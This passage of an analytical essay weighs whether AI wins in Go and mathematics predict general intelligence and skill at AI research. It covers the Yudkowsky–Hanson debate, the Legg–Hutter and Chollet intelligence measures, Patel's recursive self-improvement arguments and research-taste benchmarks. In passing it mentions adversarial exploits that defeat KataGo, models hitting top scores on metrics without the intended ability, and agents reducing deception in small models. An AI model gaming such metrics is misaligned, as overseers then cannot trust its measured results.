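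In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed out that after three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. It had a simpler design than earlier versions and used no human games. It did not need the Go knowledge people had accumulated over centuries, which Yudkowsky took as evidence that a simple system could gain ability very fast.

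Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman performance. Sorting algorithms order lists better than any person, and linear regression predicts better than people do in many fields. None of these tools had come close to general intelligence. Hanson welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but doubted that it was close to the last one needed for general intelligence.

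Hanson replies that if general intelligence needs hundreds of tools, we would still expect researchers to find a powerful new one occasionally, so finding one barely favours Yudkowsky's view. His reply is stronger against the claim about generality than against the claim about speed, because AlphaGo Zero did show that a program can go from random play to beyond human level in days once the method is right.

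Later events partly supported both sides. Language models became broadly capable through a simple training method, much as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But several companies reached similar levels at around the same time, and their models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had done without. More general systems therefore didn't come from self-play alone.

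### Measures by Legg and Hutter and by Chollet

If a win at one task is weak evidence, a better measure would cover many tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define an agent's intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum is over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, V(π, μ) is the average total reward that agent π earns there, scaled to at most 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most.

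In an invented world with only three environments, whose shortest programs are 3, 5 and 10 bits long, a specialist that earns full reward in the last and nothing elsewhere scores 2^(−10), or about 0.001, on Legg and Hutter's measure. A mediocre agent that earns half the reward in all three scores 0.079, about 80 times as much. Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue and conclude that its intelligence is very low. KataGo would do no better, because a Go network can't act at all in most other environments, and if the shortest program for Go were 2,000 bits long, perfect play would add only about 10^(−602) to its score.

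François Chollet, who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, thought that measuring skill was a mistake even across many tasks, because developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or more training data. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. Leaving out Chollet's average over different courses of training, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [w · θ · G / (P + E)]

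Here θ is the level of skill the system reaches on a task, and w is the value placed on reaching that level. P is how much of the solution the system had before it started learning, and E is how much relevant information it received while learning. G, the generalisation difficulty, is how much of the solution to the test is missing from the simplest program that does best in training.

As an invented example, suppose two systems reach the same skill (θ = 1, w = 1) on a task where G is 0.6, so a test of skill alone would rate them equally. The first started with P = 0.1 and needed E = 0.2, so it scores 2. The second started with P = 0.4 and needed E = 0.5, so it scores 0.67.

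For a Go program playing ordinary opponents, G is close to zero because whatever works best in training also works in the match, so the win adds almost nothing to the measure. The program also has far more experience than a person could. A professional who played five games a day for 20 years would play about 36,500, while KataGo's network had trained on 57 million. The frozen network acquires no skill, and Chollet treats it as a product of the training process, which he considers the intelligent system. This measure therefore distinguishes the agent from the method that trained it.

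Both measures give a Go program a very low score, but they can disagree about a system that starts with a lot of knowledge. One hypothetical example is a library of expert programs, one for each of a million simple environments, with a switch that picks the right one. It would score very high on Legg and Hutter's measure but near zero on Chollet's, because it never learns anything. Language models are somewhere between this library and a fast learner. Which one a model is closer to matters little to someone who wants it to do familiar work, but it matters to someone who expects conditions to change.

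Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score or Chollet's exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. That program's length also depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a perverse choice of language can make almost any agent look intelligent under Legg and Hutter's definition. Chollet's measure also depends on the choice of tasks.

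ARC-AGI-3 approximates part of Chollet's idea by counting the actions a model takes. This measures the model's experience within a game but not its prior knowledge, which is the other term in Chollet's denominator.

### Competence, performance and unfair tests

Failures need to be interpreted as cautiously as wins. In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone borrows the linguistic distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. For example, a tired person who muddles a sentence still knows the language.

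Firestone gives the example of images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that a vision program confidently labels as objects such as a starfish. The program had to pick from a fixed list of labels and could not label an image a pattern. When Zhou and Firestone gave people similar lists in 2019, participants chose the program's label at a rate well above chance. Part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision had come from asking them different questions. Firestone recommends placing the same limits on people and machines where possible, and otherwise adapting the test to each.

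The more likely a system with an ability would be to pass a test, the more a failure counts as evidence that a system lacks the ability. Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be able or unable to learn unfamiliar games, and the test software deletes the model's memory. If a capable model would fail this test 90% of the time and an incapable one 99%, a failure lowers the observer's belief that the model is capable from 50% to 48%. If the software kept the model's memory, so that a capable model would fail only 10% of the time and an incapable one still 99%, a failure would lower that belief to 9%. These numbers are invented, but deleted memory does partly explain GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3, which nearly tripled when its memory was restored.

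In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that critics often measure machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability. For example, they fault neural networks for needing too much data but ignore that a child sees each familiar object from thousands of angles. A machine's failure on a test can't show that it lacks something people have if people would fail the test too.

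The Go exploits are hard to explain away, because KataGo loses to legal moves in the game it trained on, and more search doesn't always prevent the loss. The losses also count as failures by Buckner's standard, because an ordinary amateur would have saved the stones. The pass attack is closer to a failure of performance, since it stops working after a small amount of search.

The exploits don't show that KataGo lacked real skill. It judges most positions better than any professional, but it lacks one specific ability that beginners have. Buckner could also point out that nobody has searched as hard for a grandmaster's weaknesses. The exploits mainly undermine the inference from a superhuman record to general competence, since in KataGo's case that inference fails even within Go.

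### From mathematics to AI research

Mathematics is the most important current case. AI systems have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. If success in mathematics predicts success at AI research, the consequences could spread to every other field, because AI systems that are better at research would build better AI.

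The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued both sides. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that companies were training models on one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this training would be pointless if models were close to learning the way people do, because they could pick up such skills on the job.

Eleven months later, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says the earlier estimate would have been at least most of a decade, and gives the speed of progress in mathematics as an important reason for the change.

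Patel does not claim in the essay that a system good at mathematics is good at everything, and he accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. But AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and Patel thinks AI research needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, and often value a conjecture for the theory it leads to. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can find out by trying it. Persistence and knowledge of many neighbouring fields would help a great deal with that work.

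Patel also cites direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led over 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This evidence bears on the question much more directly than any theorem, though METR's finding about well-scoped tasks doesn't cover choosing what to work on.

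Cindy Wu, replying to the essay on social media, objected that Patel had skipped the hard part, which is turning a vague goal into a metric that a model can optimise without gaming it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good metrics exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. A discovery made for one purpose also often helps with others. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, and it is now the network design behind modern language models.

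The video-game example also supports the objection. The best models score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 when they use their own memory features, yet Patel says in the same conversation that GPT-6 is still a narrow intelligence that could not do a video editor's job. Models can reach the top score on a metric without fully having the ability it was meant to measure, and someone then has to think of a better metric.

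Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical about speed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that a rapid feedback loop would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. His forecast seems to have shortened, since one chapter of an earlier interview with Patel is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

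Erdil's main doubt is about AI research, not mathematics. Erdil questions whether AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could keep finding improvements fast enough for each round to speed up the next. Even if AI becomes excellent at research, experiments could still run short of computing power. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online shop for video games, and so gives such broad success little weight as a sign that full automation is near.

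### Tests of research judgement

Patel and a sceptic who thinks AI is good only where answers are easy to check both expect AI to prove more theorems, so new proofs can't settle much between them. Tests of how well AI does research are more useful. Several groups have tried to measure research taste, the judgement of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of it, designing experiments for a problem that someone else has chosen. The model proposes experiments on one of eight AI research tasks, a separate coding agent carries them out, and the model decides what to try next. Using the same coding agent for everyone separates judgement from programming skill. The score is how much computing a model needs to match the best human expert's result. Claude Opus 5.5 matched it with less than half the computing the expert used (a multiplier of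 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt.

That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The models' final scores have not accelerated and double about every 14.6 months. Models are therefore improving much faster in how soon they reach good results than in how good their final results are, and forecasts based only on the efficiency trend will look more dramatic.

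Models also do well on other tests with a clear score. Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures of alignment, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best method against deception beat ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

The results are much worse when no such score exists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers had rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings. The team kept 92 comparisons in which a researcher was highly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Other researchers' ratings agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the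 time, and the other models' results were within the range that guessing could produce.

Even the 60% could be due to chance. On 92 questions, a guesser's score typically varies by about 5 percentage points either side of 50%. If all 19 models tested had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5 did show some signs of doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts.

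Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at predicting which proposals researchers prefer, although Baig and colleagues count both among the leading models on general tests of agents. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, so a model can settle an open problem in mathematics and still show no clear ability at this task. A test this small could miss a slight ability, but a model at the human level should have scored clearly above chance.

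Some of the failure may reflect performance rather than underlying competence. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, contrary to the rubric for raters included in their instructions. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 affected pairs.

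Buckner's complaint applies to the human side of the comparison. Before discussion, and with low-confidence cases included, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The 77% reflects their opinions after discussion on the clearest cases, and the models had no discussion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right.

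In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare models' proposals with what researchers later published, instead of relying on raters' opinions. They gave six models the literature up to 2025 and collected over 90,000 proposals in four fields. The models matched the broad directions of 2026 research but were far behind in the concrete approaches. This test has its own bias, since it would count a good idea that no human pursued as a miss.

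The same division appears outside AI research. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Ordinary work also remains harder for models than their benchmark scores suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that score highest on Epoch's index of general capability.

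Success in mathematics has therefore predicted fairly well how models do in the parts of AI research that have a clear score, as TasteVal now directly confirms. So far it has been a poor guide to how well they choose what to study. How much that matters depends on whether Patel is right that AI research can advance mainly by trying things and measuring the result. One could test this by letting models and experienced researchers each choose a set of projects, having the same agents carry out both sets with equal computing budgets, and comparing how much the results improve the next model.
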